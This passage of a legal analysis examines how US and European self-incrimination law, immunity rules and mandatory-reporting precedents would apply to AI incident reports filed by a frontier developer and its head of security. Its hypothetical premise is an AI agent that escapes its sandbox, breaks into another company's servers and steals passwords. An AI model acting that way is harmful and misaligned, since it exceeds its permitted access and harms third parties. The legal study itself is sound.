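Bare use immunity would give the head of security almost no protection. The statement would stay out of court, but the prosecutor could read it, find the email and show that to the jury instead. The order would also be invalid under Counselman, so the head of security could keep refusing. Derivative-use immunity gives much better protection, but only as long as nobody else brings the email forward. An engineer who felt ignored might take it to investigators on their own initiative, and the prosecutor could then use it.

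The date each piece of evidence reached the prosecutor would matter a great deal. If Colby's lawyers or a whistleblower had produced the email on the Tuesday, the prosecutor could seal a copy before any statement existed, much as Walsh's staff did with their interviews. If the email arrived a month later, the prosecutor would have to show that nobody had looked for it because of the statement.

The prosecutor can still use all the evidence against Tarn under all three grades of immunity. Immunity protects only the person who testifies, and Rehnquist wrote in Braswell that evidence obtained by immunising an employee "may of course be used freely against the corporation". The attorney general could quote the statement in a claim for civil penalties. If Colby obtained the statement, its lawyers could question Tarn's witnesses about it in the negligence case.

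### What a legislature could give a company

Tarn cannot get an immunity order, because the federal statute covers only individuals and Tarn has no privilege against self-incrimination for immunity to replace. A legislature would have to pass a law to protect a company's incident report.

When the government compels a person to testify, it must grant at least derivative-use immunity, which bars prosecutors from using the testimony or any evidence found through it. Companies have no constitutional right to this protection, so a legislature could bar only the use of the report itself, also bar evidence found through it, or rule out enforcement action altogether. It could also extend the protection to civil fines and private lawsuits, which immunity orders do not cover and which matter more to a frontier developer than criminal prosecution, which is unlikely.

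Copying the Kastigar standard into an AI reporting law would be a mistake. Unlike an individual's compelled statement, which is one person's account, a developer's report may draw on dozens of engineers, who then read it, discuss it and repair what it describes. After North, a defence lawyer could argue that the report had influenced the testimony of every one of them. Illinois would have a further problem, because its law sends the report straight to the attorney general, who brings the cases. Unless the state sent reports to an office that does not litigate, the attorney general's lawyers would begin each case having already read the document they had to prove they did not use.

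## When a duty to report overrides the right to silence

A witness can refuse to answer an official's questions if the answers could help convict them, but someone who has to file a form has much less freedom to refuse. Over the past century the Supreme Court has let governments demand tax returns, business records and accident reports from people who might incriminate themselves by complying. It has excused people only from reporting duties aimed at groups the law already treated as criminal.

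Tarn is a company, so it has no privilege against self-incrimination. The cases matter for people on whom a reporting law directly places the duty, such as a founder who never incorporated or an employee whom a statute makes personally responsible. The federal oil-spill law, for example, places the duty on whoever is in charge of a ship or a drilling site.

### Objecting on the form

In 1921, during Prohibition, Manley Sullivan made at least $10,000 net from selling liquor illegally, and he filed no tax return for that year, according to the appeals court in *Sullivan v. United States*. He argued that he could not declare the money without admitting how he had made it, and the appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 1927. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that most of the questions on the form were harmless, so Sullivan had to file it and object to particular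 questions. He could not "draw a conjurer's circle around the whole matter" by declaring that any answer would endanger him. Holmes thought it extreme to claim that the amount of a person's income was privileged, but he did not decide which answers Sullivan could have withheld.

Roy Garner gave his occupation on his 1965 tax return as "professional gambler" and reported large gambling winnings for three years, without claiming the privilege against self-incrimination. Prosecutors later charged him with conspiring to bet on fixed horse races, and they showed the jury his returns to rebut his claim that his dealings with the other conspirators were innocent. In *Garner v. United States* (1976), Justice Powell, writing for six of the eight justices who took part, held that prosecutors could use the returns this way. A person who is required to give information, and discloses it when they could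 have claimed the privilege, has not been compelled to incriminate themselves. Only the filer knows whether an innocent-looking answer could be incriminating, so the filer must raise the objection. Powell added that a taxpayer can complete the form at leisure and with a lawyer's help.

Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, accepted the result because a taxpayer who claims the privilege in good faith, even mistakenly, does not commit the crime of wilfully failing to file. Without that safeguard, claiming the privilege would be a gamble. (Congress tightened the confidentiality of tax returns later in 1976, but that did not change the constitutional rule.)

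*Garner* weakens the position of Tarn's head of security. The state laws require only a few basic facts, and none requires a company to say whether anyone had warned it, so a prosecutor would argue that the head of security volunteered the engineer's email. A 72-hour deadline leaves less time than a taxpayer has to file a return, but enough to call a lawyer.

### The wholesaler's invoices

Under the required-records rule, the privilege against self-incrimination does not cover records that a genuine regulatory scheme requires a person to keep. The rule comes from *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a fruit and vegetable wholesaler. Wartime price-control regulations required him to preserve the kinds of invoices and sales records he had always kept, and the Office of Price Administration subpoenaed them in September 1944.

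Shapiro's lawyer asked whether handing over the records would give his client immunity. The presiding official replied that Shapiro would have whatever immunity "flows as a matter of law", and he turned out to have none. According to Shapiro, investigators took a customer's name from the invoices and used it to find evidence of illegal tie-in sales, in which a seller makes customers buy one product to get another.

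The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the privilege for private papers does not extend to records that the law requires people to keep so that the government can regulate their transactions. He relied partly on the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who had argued that the state orders a trader to keep books but not to commit a crime, so any crime the books record was the trader's choice. Vinson accepted that there must be limits on what the government can make people write down, but he did not define them.

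The dissenters thought he had left almost none. Justice Felix Frankfurter objected that Congress could now turn private papers into public ones simply by telling people to keep them. Justice Robert Jackson observed that the criminal law would be much easier to enforce if every citizen had to keep a diary of where they were, with whom, and what they were doing. A complete activity log of an AI agent comes fairly close to the diary Jackson meant as an absurd example, except that it records what a machine did.

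### Communists, gamblers and sawn-off shotguns

The Court began to mark the limits in *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965). A 1950 statute required members of the Communist Party to register with the government, and membership could help prove a crime under other federal laws. The justices ruled 8–0 for the members. Brennan, who wrote the opinion, later explained in his concurrence in *Grosso v. United States* (1968) that tax returns contain neutral questions for the whole public, whereas the registration form's questions were directed at "a highly selective group inherently suspect of criminal activities". The 1950 Act barred prosecutors from offering a member's registration in evidence but let them use it as a lead, and the Court held that this protection was not enough to replace the privilege against self-incrimination.

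Federal law taxed people who took bets, at $50 a year plus 10 per cent of the wagers. It also made them register their addresses and the names of their employees, and display a tax stamp at their place of business. Tax offices kept a list of everyone who had paid and gave it to any prosecutor who asked. Nearly every state prohibited gambling, so registering amounted to admitting a crime. Prosecutors often used the stamps as evidence at trial.

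In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to one to reverse the conviction of a Connecticut man who had neither registered as a gambler nor paid the federal occupational tax on gambling. Earlier decisions had reasoned that a gambler could avoid incriminating himself by giving up gambling. Justice John Marshall Harlan rejected this, writing that the privilege was meant to shield "the guilty and imprudent" as well as the innocent. By the same reasoning, a legislature could not defeat an individual developer's claim to the privilege just because nobody has to train a frontier model.

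Harlan also wrote *Grosso*, which the Court decided on the same day and which concerned the monthly return for the 10 per cent tax. There he restated the required-records rule as three conditions:

1. The purpose of the government's inquiry must be essentially regulatory.
2. The government must get the information by requiring people to preserve records of a kind that they have customarily kept.
3. The records must have taken on "public aspects" that make them at least analogous to public documents.

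The gambling returns plainly failed the first and third conditions, so Harlan did not say how much weight each one carries or whether all three are necessary.

In both cases, the government had proposed that the Court keep the registration duty but forbid prosecutors to use what gamblers disclosed. Harlan called this compromise attractive in principle but rejected it. Congress had plainly wanted prosecutors to have the lists, and a ban would have required state prosecutors to prove in every gambling case that their evidence was not derived from a tax form. He thought Congress should decide whether to impose such a ban.

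Chief Justice Earl Warren, the only dissenter, argued that the sharing of the lists was the problem, so the Court should have struck that down and kept the registration duty. He pointed out that the gambling taxes had raised $115 million in the past several years. He had a point that registration harmed gamblers because of who read the forms. An incident report that reaches an attorney general can harm its filer for the same reason.

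The third case decided that day, *Haynes v. United States*, applied the same reasoning to guns. The historian Leonard Levy (1986) explains in *Marchetti v. United States* that the Court regarded the owner of a sawn-off shotgun as a suspect, whom the government could not force to register the weapon.

Within the year, Congress did what Harlan had said it could do. It rewrote the National Firearms Act so that the maker or seller registered the weapon, and it added a use bar. The bar prohibited using anything in a person's application or registration, directly or indirectly, as evidence against that person in a criminal case about an offence committed before or at the time of filing. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about unregistered hand grenades, the Court upheld the new law without dissent. Justice William Douglas also relied on the government's assurance that in practice it did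 not pass the registrations to other law enforcement agencies. The defendants objected that their registrations could still be used against them for later crimes. Douglas replied that the privilege does not protect people against incrimination for crimes they have yet to commit.

*Haynes* and *Freed* together show a legislature repairing an invalid duty to report. The legislature changed who had to file and what prosecutors could do with the filing, while the weapons and most of the owners stayed the same.

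### Drivers who have to stop

*California v. Byers* (1971) is the hardest of these decisions and the most useful for AI. California requires a driver in an accident that damages property to stop and leave a name and address. The state charged a driver named Byers with overtaking illegally and with failing to stop. Stopping to leave his name would have identified him as the driver who had just overtaken illegally. The California Supreme Court ruled that the duty was valid only if prosecutors could not use the information, and it imposed that restriction itself. The US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the Constitution did not require the restriction.

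Four of the five, led by Chief Justice Warren Burger, saw hardly any conflict with the privilege. They took the relevant group to be all California drivers, and reasoned that driving is lawful and being in an accident is not a crime. They also regarded giving one's name as a neutral act that communicates almost nothing. The dissenters found this unbelievable, and Justice Hugo Black asked what could be more testimonial than a man's own statement that he had just been in an accident.

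Harlan, who cast the deciding vote, agreed with the dissenters that Byers ran a real risk of convicting himself by stopping. But he did not accept that a real risk always entitles a person to silence or to a restriction on how prosecutors use what the person discloses. He thought that advancing technology would make governments need ever more information from individuals, and that if every real risk led to a restriction, the state could not combine reporting duties with criminal penalties for the same conduct. So he weighed how much the state needed the information, whether it wanted it for a purpose other than prosecution, how much it asked people to disclose, and how badly a restriction would hamper prosecutors. The state asked Byers for very little, only a name and address, and still had to prove the rest of its case without his help.

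Harlan's method explains the result better than Burger's, which requires treating an obviously incriminating act as harmless. But Harlan's is less predictable, because a judge could weigh the same four factors differently for a longer form.

### Foreign bank accounts

The required-records rule got its most thorough modern test in tax-evasion cases. Americans whose foreign bank accounts total more than a certain amount must report them to the Treasury each year and keep records of the name on each account, its number and type, the bank, and the highest balance. In about 2010, grand juries began to subpoena these records from suspected tax evaders. A suspect who produced the records might admit to having an undeclared account, and one who said there were none might admit to breaking the record-keeping law.

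Seven federal appeals courts ruled on the question, all for the government: the Ninth Circuit in 2011, the Fifth and Seventh in 2012, the Second, Fourth and Eleventh in 2013, and the Third in 2015. Judge Richard Wesley (2013) gave the Second Circuit's reasons in *In Re: Grand Jury Subpoena Dated February 2, 2012*. The trial court in that case had held an anonymous account holder in contempt and imposed a fine of $1,000 a day, suspended during the appeal.

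On the first condition, the account holder had a reasonable argument. The stated purpose of the law behind the record-keeping rule is to require records useful in "criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations", which lists "criminal" first. Wesley replied that a law can serve both criminal and civil purposes and still be essentially regulatory. Several agencies with no power to prosecute, including the Federal Reserve, also use the data. He adopted the Eleventh Circuit's test of whether the requirement applies "exclusively or almost exclusively to people engaged in criminal activity". The requirement did not meet that description, because owning a foreign account is legal.

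On the second condition, the account holder argued that tax evaders are advised not to keep such records. Wesley declined to look at "the custom of only the miscreants", and people generally do know where their money is. On the third, he held that any record required by a valid regulatory law has public aspects for that reason alone.

That last holding makes the third condition almost redundant, because it requires only that the law demanding the record be valid, which the first condition largely settles. The account holder also could not cite a case in which the government had lost because a record was not customarily kept. In practice, the appeals courts mainly ask whether the law singles out people who are probably criminals.

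The answer has favoured the government in many kinds of activity. Wesley cited a psychiatrist who had to hand over patient files from a clinic that gave out sedatives without medical need, and travellers who had to declare more than $5,000 in cash. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Appeal Brief*, filed in the early 1990s against a used-car dealer suspected of tampering with odometers, likewise argued that although some dealers cheat, selling a car is not "ordinarily criminally suspect", a phrase it quotes from an earlier ruling.

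The brief also relied on *Baltimore City Department of Social Services v. Bouknight* (1990). Jacqueline Bouknight had regained custody of her abused son under a court's supervision, then refused to say where he was. The Supreme Court held that she could not use the privilege to avoid producing the child, because she had accepted custody under a scheme whose purpose was not criminal prosecution. The justices left open whether prosecutors could later use what she revealed by producing him. A state can therefore establish that someone must report and still have to argue about whether the report can be used at trial.

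### The oil spill in Boggie Creek

The closest precedent for an AI incident report is the oil spill notice that Congress introduced in 1970. It required the operator of a leaking facility to tell the government about an accidental spill and made the operator automatically liable to a fine. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Settles Circuit Split, Validates Oil Spill Penalties Based on Self-Notification* (1980), both duties were new, and operators challenged the scheme almost constantly from the start.

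L. O. Ward traded as L. O. Ward Oil & Gas Operations, but he was an individual, so the rule that denies companies the privilege against self-incrimination did not apply to him. In March 1975 oil escaped from a pit at a drilling site he leased near Enid, Oklahoma, and reached Boggie Creek. Ward notified the Environmental Protection Agency on 2 April and later sent a fuller written report. The agency forwarded the report to the Coast Guard, which fined him $500.

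Ward could have gone to prison for a year if he had kept quiet. In return for the notice, the statute barred the government from using it, or "information obtained by the exploitation of such notification", against the person in any criminal case except one for perjury or a false statement. This derivative-use protection did not cover civil fines, including the one the Coast Guard imposed on Ward.

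Ward argued that the fine was criminal in substance, so the government was using his compelled words to punish him. A jury found that his site had spilled the oil, and the trial judge halved the fine to $250 because Ward had been diligent in cleaning up. The appeals court agreed with Ward about the privilege against self-incrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed it, eight to one, in *United States v. Ward* (1980).

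Rehnquist, then an associate justice, used a two-step test. He first asked whether Congress had meant the penalty to be civil, and concluded that it had, because Congress called it a "civil penalty" and put it right after a criminal one. He then asked whether the penalty was so punitive in purpose or effect that it was criminal despite that label, which requires "the clearest proof". The Court had a list of seven factors for this, such as whether the penalty depends on a guilty state of mind. Rehnquist thought only one factor helped Ward, because an 1899 statute already made the same spill a crime. He gave it little weight because the two penalties were in separate laws passed 70 years apart.

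Ward also relied on *Boyd v. United States*, an 1886 decision that had treated the forfeiture of a merchant's goods as "quasi-criminal". Rehnquist distinguished it partly because Boyd had risked damaging himself in a later criminal case, while the oil law protected Ward by barring the use of his report in one. The protection Congress gave to people who reported spills thus helped the government to fine Ward.

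Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Marshall, agreed that the penalty was civil, but for a better reason. The money went into a fund that paid for cleaning up spills. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He would have asked whether the liability was really criminal and, if so, whether the state demanded the information to impose it. The fine was unrelated to the cost of the cleanup, for which Ward was separately liable. The Coast Guard had to impose it for every spill, even one that the operator could not have prevented. That convinced Stevens that the report existed at least partly to produce fines. He would have let the government use it to recover its cleanup costs but not to punish.

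Congress weakened the clause after the Exxon Valdez disaster, although the captain's case probably shows the old wording at its strongest. In March 1989 Joseph Hazelwood radioed the Coast Guard that his tanker was aground off Alaska and leaking oil. Alaska convicted him of negligently discharging it. A state appeals court reversed the conviction in 1992 because the evidence came from his report. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed the following year, holding that prosecutors may use evidence they would inevitably have discovered without the report. Others would soon have noticed a leaking supertanker on a reef, but people outside Tarn might not have found the engineer's email.

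The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 narrowed the protection in two ways. It inserted the word "natural" before "person", so the bar now protects only human beings. Until then, corporations could also claim the protection because the statute defines "person" to include them. The Act also deleted the phrase about exploiting the notification, so prosecutors can follow the leads in a notice as long as they keep the notice itself out of evidence. At the same time, Congress raised the maximum prison term for failing to report from one year to five.

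Congress did not change the parallel clause for chemicals. Section 103 of the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA), the law behind the Superfund cleanup programme, requires whoever is in charge of a facility to report a large release of a hazardous substance immediately. Its bar on using the report still reads as the oil clause did in Ward's time. A refinery therefore gets different protection for reporting an oil spill than for reporting a toxic chemical release, although the two reports are much the same.

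Suppose a state copied each clause into an AI law that required both Tarn and its head of security to report. An investigator reads the report, asks for the engineer's email and wants to use it in a criminal trial.

| Clause copied | Email usable against Tarn? | Email usable against the head of security? |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms registration, since 1968 | Yes | No |
| Oil spills, 1970 to 1990 | No | No |
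| Oil spills, since 1990 | Yes | Yes |
| Hazardous releases, since 1980 | No | No |

Under all four clauses, the Illinois attorney general could still quote the report when seeking a civil penalty, and Colby could still use it in a negligence suit. So even the most generous clause would do little to make Tarn's lawyers more willing to report.

### Would an AI developer count as a suspect?

None of the American state laws currently puts the duty on a named employee. If one copied the phrase "person in charge" from the oil law, Tarn's head of security would have to report personally and could invoke these cases.

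The strongest argument for a right to silence begins with the type of incident. The report describes entering another company's servers and stealing its passwords, both of which are covered by computer-crime laws. That looks like the "area permeated with criminal statutes" in *Albertson*. The group that must report is also small, because only a few companies train models at this scale and only those that have had a serious incident must report. In Illinois the report goes straight to the attorney general, as the gamblers' names went to prosecutors, and all three state laws allow it to go to the police first in the most urgent cases.

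Most of this argument fails under *Byers*. The plurality treated all drivers as the regulated group, not only those who had crashed, so a court would probably include everyone who trains a frontier model, whether or not anything went wrong. That group is small enough to be selective, but the test also requires it to be suspect, and training a frontier model is legal. Wesley quoted a 1979 ruling that the duties the Supreme Court had struck down made people reveal facts that would "almost necessarily" provide the basis for prosecuting them. Reports of an agent's break-in rarely do that, because prosecutors would usually have to prove that a person acted knowingly or recklessly, and most reports of runaway agents will describe an accident. The bank-records law was upheld even though it names criminal investigations as its first purpose, so sending incident reports to an attorney general is unlikely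 to invalidate the duty to report.

A court would therefore probably hold that AI developers are not inherently suspect. A badly drafted statute could still lead it to the opposite conclusion. If the statute required reports only of "unlawful" intrusions, or asked the signer to state what they personally knew about the flaw and when, the form would begin to resemble the one that communists had to fill in.

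The second condition in *Grosso* gives the head of security a better argument. Any software company keeps activity logs and emails about bugs, but someone writes an incident report after the event, from memory and investigation, because a statute requires it. Harlan held in *Marchetti* that demanding information unrelated to a person's existing records was not significantly different from demanding oral testimony. The state would cite a footnote in the same opinion, where Harlan saw no meaningful difference between having to keep records for inspection and having to file them. But that footnote is about filing records that already exist, and requiring a new account of an accident goes further.

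If the required-records rule did not apply, the state would have to rely on *Byers*, and the balance would be closer than it was for drivers. The state needs the information at least as much, and California, for example, sends its reports to an emergency office that does not prosecute. But the report must include much more than a name. A restriction on use would also hinder prosecutors far less. California has a great many car accidents each year, and a bar on using drivers' statements would complicate prosecution in a large share of them. There will probably be a few dozen critical safety incidents at most, even if developers report all of them. Under Harlan's reasoning, a judge could uphold the reporting duty for AI and still bar the use of a report against the individual who signs it.

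Under *Ward*, the state could still use the individual's report to impose a civil penalty unless there was the clearest proof that the penalty was punitive. An employee facing a $1 million penalty would have a stronger argument than the one *Ward* rejected for a $500 penalty, particularly if the money went to the state's general funds rather than towards repairing the damage. But courts have seldom found the proof clear enough.

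Under *Sullivan*, an individual's safest course is to file on time, give the date and a plain description of the event, and claim the privilege in writing against any question about what they personally knew. A reporting law could make this easier by providing a box for the claim and exempting anyone who ticks it in good faith from the penalty for an incomplete report. Tarn's head of security mentioned the engineer's email on the Wednesday without claiming the privilege, and so probably gave up the right to keep that part of the report out of a criminal trial.

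## The right to silence in Europe

Tarn's head of security probably lost the American privilege against self-incrimination by mentioning the engineer's email without objecting. European human-rights judges would be more forgiving, because they look mainly at how prosecutors later use a compelled answer. They also treat many fines as criminal punishment. But companies have little more protection in Europe than in the United States.

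Europe's right to silence comes from Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union. Article 6 guarantees a fair trial to anyone facing a criminal charge. It does not mention silence, but the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against those countries, treats the right to silence as part of a fair trial. The Strasbourg court is separate from the EU, whose own court is the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

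The European Court of Human Rights decides for itself whether a charge is criminal, considering the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as how national law classifies the offence. Under this test, a Dutch tax fine of less than €900 counted as criminal. In *Ward*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court largely deferred to Congress's label.

### The chief executive's answers

The European Court of Human Rights first upheld the right to silence in *Case of Funke v. France* (1993). Jean-Gustave Funke admitted to French customs officers in 1980 that he had bank accounts abroad. He agreed to give them three years of statements but then refused, and the French courts fined him 1,200 francs plus a sum for each day of delay. Customs never prosecuted him over the accounts. The Court found a violation by eight votes to one, because customs had secured his conviction to get documents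 it believed existed, without being sure. The Court gave its reasons in a single paragraph, which left governments unsure what they could still demand.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996) gave a fuller answer. Ernest Saunders was chief executive of the brewer Guinness when it took over the drinks company Distillers in 1986. During the bid, people working for Guinness propped up its share price by secretly promising to cover the losses of investors who bought its shares. The trade secretary appointed inspectors, who interviewed Saunders nine times in 1987. He faced up to two years in prison if he refused to answer, even if his answers might incriminate him.

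The inspectors' transcripts went to prosecutors, who spent three days reading extracts to the jury. Saunders testified that he had not known about a £5 million payment to one of Guinness's helpers until the inspectors showed him the invoice. Prosecutors used his answers to the inspectors to contradict him. The jury convicted him on 12 counts. An appeal court quashed one conviction and halved his five-year sentence.

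The British government argued that Saunders had never incriminated himself, since his answers were denials and explanations. The Strasbourg judges replied that even "mere information on questions of fact" can help a prosecutor, for example by undermining what the defendant says at trial. The government also argued that complex fraud is too hard to prosecute without such answers. The judges rejected this too, by 16 votes to four, holding that the public interest could not justify using compelled answers to incriminate a defendant.

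The judges accepted the interviews themselves, reasoning that inspectors could hardly regulate companies if every inquiry had to follow the rules of a criminal trial. A government may therefore force a person to explain an accident, as long as prosecutors do not use the explanation to convict that person. The US Supreme Court refused to impose a similar restriction in *Byers*, the case about drivers who must stop after a collision.

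In 1998 Britain's Attorney General told prosecutors to stop relying on compelled answers. The Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 then amended the Companies Act 1985 and several similar laws. Since April 2000, prosecutors have not been allowed to use a person's compelled answers as evidence at that person's trial, or ask questions about them, unless the defence raises them first. They may still use the answers to prosecute someone for lying to the inspectors. The Committee of Ministers, which supervises how states carry out Strasbourg judgments, closed its supervision of the case in *Resolution ResDH(2004)88* (2004). The reform did not help Saunders, whose conviction the House of Lords upheld in 2002.

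The British clause gives less protection than an American immunity order. It does not exclude evidence that investigators find by following up an answer, and it applies only to criminal trials. In *McCormick* (1998), the Court of Appeal let the government use compelled statements in a civil case to ban a director from running companies. If a similar clause protected Tarn's head of security, it would work like bare use immunity, and prosecutors could still show the jury the engineer's email.

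### Drivers and taxpayers

When a camera catches a speeding car, police in many countries ask its registered keeper who was driving. In *Weh v. Austria* (2004), the keeper named somebody else and gave an incomplete address, and the authorities fined him 900 schillings for inaccurate information. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, by four votes to three. The police had no suspect when they asked, so the majority considered the link between the question and a prosecution of Weh "remote and hypothetical". The dissenters found this unrealistic because, if Weh had admitted to driving, the police would have turned their case against unknown offenders into a case against him.

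The dissenters had the stronger argument, and three years later the European Court of Human Rights relied on different reasons in *O'Halloran and Francis v. the United Kingdom* (2007). One keeper admitted that he had been driving, and a court used the admission to convict him of speeding. The other refused to answer, which made him liable to a fine of up to £1,000. The European Court conceded that it had found a violation in every earlier case where a state had directly compelled a suspect to help prove his own guilt, but it ruled against both men by 15 votes to two.

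The judges asked how severe the compulsion was, what safeguards existed and how prosecutors used the answer. They reasoned that people who keep cars accept a regulatory regime, because cars can cause grave injury. The police could ask only who was driving, and a keeper who could not reasonably have known committed no offence. Prosecutors still had to prove the speeding itself.

The argument about accepting regulation applies easily to companies that train frontier models, but the argument about a single narrow question does not. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice for these companies calls for an analysis of an incident's root causes, including any safeguards that failed. An explanation of why an agent escaped would supply much more of a criminal case than a driver's name does, so a court would probably treat it more like Saunders's answers.

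The head of security would first have to show that the state had compelled them personally. The EU's AI Act places both the reporting duty and the fines for breaking it on the company, so a prosecutor would argue that any pressure on the head of security came from their employer. Saunders had a much stronger case because he could have been jailed for refusing to answer questions.

The law also does not protect people who lie in a compulsory report. In 1991 the British tax authority required Brian Allen to list his assets, with a penalty of up to £300 if he failed to do so. His list left out shares, properties and bank accounts held through offshore companies. A jury convicted him of cheating the revenue, partly because of the false list, and the judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously declared his complaint inadmissible in *Allen v. the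 United Kingdom* (2002). It reasoned that tax systems could hardly function without compulsory declarations, and that Allen's false declaration was itself the crime, whereas Saunders's answers had concerned things he had already done.

Allen would have had a strong argument against prosecution for earlier tax fraud if he had submitted an accurate list that exposed it and prosecutors had then charged him. Lord Hutton made this point when he gave the House of Lords' judgment in Allen's British appeal, as Taxation (2002) reported.

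Legal advice in Europe therefore differs from advice in the United States, where, after *Garner*, a person should object on the form itself. A European who personally has to answer under threat of a penalty should answer truthfully and object if prosecutors offer the answer at trial.

### Documents the authorities already know about

The engineer's email existed before anyone demanded it, unlike the head of security's written account. In *Saunders* the judges said that the right does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as a blood sample or papers that police seize under a warrant. But Funke's bank statements also existed independently of his will, and he won. The European Court of Human Rights tried to reconcile the two rulings in *Case of De Legé v. the Netherlands* (2022).

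The Dutch tax authority knew from data stolen from a Luxembourg bank that Levinus de Legé had held an account there. When he refused to complete its forms about foreign accounts, a judge ordered him to complete them and hand over his bank statements, or pay €5,000 a day up to €50,000. He complied. The tax inspector used the statements, but not the forms, to recalculate his fines. The fines fell because the original estimates had been too high.

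The Strasbourg judges unanimously found no violation. They held that the right does not cover specific, relevant documents that existed before the demand and that the authorities know about. It does protect suspects against a "fishing expedition", in which officials make them produce whatever incriminating papers there may be. The judges reasoned that handing over an unknown document resembles making a statement, since both give the authorities new information. Escobar Veas (2023), in *De Legé v. the Netherlands*, compares this reasoning with that of the US Supreme Court, which distinguished similarly between the accountants' papers in *Fisher* and the 13,120 pages in *Hubbell*.

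An incident report could therefore make the engineer's email easier to obtain, because investigators could ask for that one email. Without the report, investigators who suspected that someone had warned the head of security would have to demand all of the head of security's messages about the sandbox, which looks like a fishing expedition. A defence lawyer would object that the investigators knew of the email only through a compelled report. *De Legé* does not settle that objection, because the Dutch authority had learned of the account from Belgian officials, not from De Legé himself.

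The forms that De Legé completed raised a harder problem, which the Dutch Supreme Court had addressed in 2013. It held that an inspector may compel a taxpayer to make statements for a tax assessment, but that if the statements might also support a fine or a prosecution, the state must protect the taxpayer's right not to incriminate himself. Dutch legislation had no such protection, so the court told judges to provide it. In *Marchetti*, the US Supreme Court had left that step to Congress.

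### What companies must tell the EU

The Strasbourg judgments on silence mostly concern individuals, and the court has not settled how far they apply to companies. The EU's Court of Justice gave companies a narrower right in *Orkem v Commission* (1989). The European Commission suspected plastics producers of fixing prices and demanded information from Orkem, a French chemicals company. The judges held that a company must supply facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove that it broke competition law, but that the Commission may not make it admit the infringement. They upheld the questions about who had attended the producers' meetings and struck out others that asked Orkem to describe measures for supporting price rises and systems for sharing out sales.

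Later judgments, which the European Court of Human Rights summarised in *De Legé*, made the rule more precise. In 2010 the EU's General Court held that a company need not describe the purpose and results of a meeting when the Commission clearly suspects that the purpose was to restrict competition. A company that answers such a question cannot complain afterwards. In *Qualcomm* (January 2021) the Court of Justice added that the Commission may demand documents that do not yet exist, unless writing them would involve an admission.

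The distinction between facts and admissions is hard to defend in principle because, as the Strasbourg judges noted in *Saunders*, a statement of fact can be as damaging as a confession. The best argument for the distinction is practical. A cartel's members hold most of the evidence against it, and the American collective-entity rule rests on the same kind of reasoning.

Five days after *Qualcomm*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *DB v Consob*, a case about an individual. Italy's financial regulator, Consob, had fined DB €300,000 for insider trading and another €50,000 for failing to cooperate, according to Agence Europe's *EU law allows natural person accused of insider trading to remain silent*. DB had refused to answer questions at a hearing. Italy argued that the rule for companies should also apply to individuals, as Pereira de Sousa (2021) explains. The Court rejected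 the analogy and held that authorities may not penalise a natural person for refusing to give answers that could establish their liability for a crime or for an offence that carries administrative penalties of a criminal nature.

This right is much wider than Orkem's because it covers factual information that might support a conviction or affect the penalty. According to eucrim's *CJEU delivers landmark judgment on right to silence in administrative punitive proceedings*, it applies both when the proceedings may end in a punitive fine and when prosecutors may later use the evidence in a criminal case against the same person. It does not excuse every refusal to cooperate, so DB still had to attend the hearing.

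### Questions from the AI Office

Tarn's incident report would probably lead to more questions. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, require a developer to hand over the documents it must keep and any other information needed to check whether it complies with the Act. A developer that refuses, or gives misleading answers, risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks its main duties.

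Article 91 does not mention a right to silence. The Court of Justice would probably apply *Orkem*, because the Commission investigates AI developers much as it investigates suspected cartels and can fine both a share of their turnover. Suppose the AI Office sends Tarn four requests, and a national authority considering a prosecution then puts the same requests to Tarn's head of security.

| Request | Tarn | Head of security, as a suspect |
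|---|---|---|
| When did the agent enter Colby's servers? | Must answer | May refuse |
| Supply the engineer's email about the sandbox flaw | Must supply it | Probably must supply it |
| Write a chronology of what staff did after the warning | Must write it, without admitting an infringement | May refuse |
| Explain why Tarn broke its duty to reduce the risk | May refuse | May refuse |

The facts Tarn must supply under the first three requests would be enough for a strong case against it, so its right to refuse the fourth gives it little protection. It has even less protection for what it has already reported. Its report mentioned the email, and a company that volunteers information cannot later claim that the Commission forced the disclosure.

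The judgment in *DB v Consob* protects people who face punishment themselves, but it does not settle whether an employee asked to answer the AI Office on the company's behalf can refuse because a national prosecutor might read the answer. Tarn could avoid the problem by having a lawyer reply, which Article 91 allows.

### Germany's rule on data-breach notices

German law gives much stronger protection to one kind of compulsory report. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation that loses control of personal data to notify the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Section 42(4) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows this notice to be used in criminal proceedings against the notifier only with the notifier's consent, and section 43(4) sets the same condition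 for administrative fine proceedings. Both provisions also cover the notices that organisations must send to the people whose data leaked, and both protect the notifier's close relatives.

In 1981 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the case of a bankrupt man who had refused to answer questions about his affairs for fear of incriminating himself. It held that he had to answer because his creditors needed the information, but that prosecutors could not use his answers without his consent. The legislature later wrote this rule into insolvency law and, in 2009, into data-protection law.

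The German clauses forbid any "use" of the notice. Many German lawyers understand the same word in insolvency law to also cover evidence that investigators find through a compelled answer. On that reading, the notifier gets something close to derivative-use immunity, including against fines. Section 40(4) adds a right to refuse to answer the regulator's further questions when doing so would create a risk of prosecution or a fine. The regulator may still order the notifier to improve its security, and people whose data leaked may still sue for compensation.

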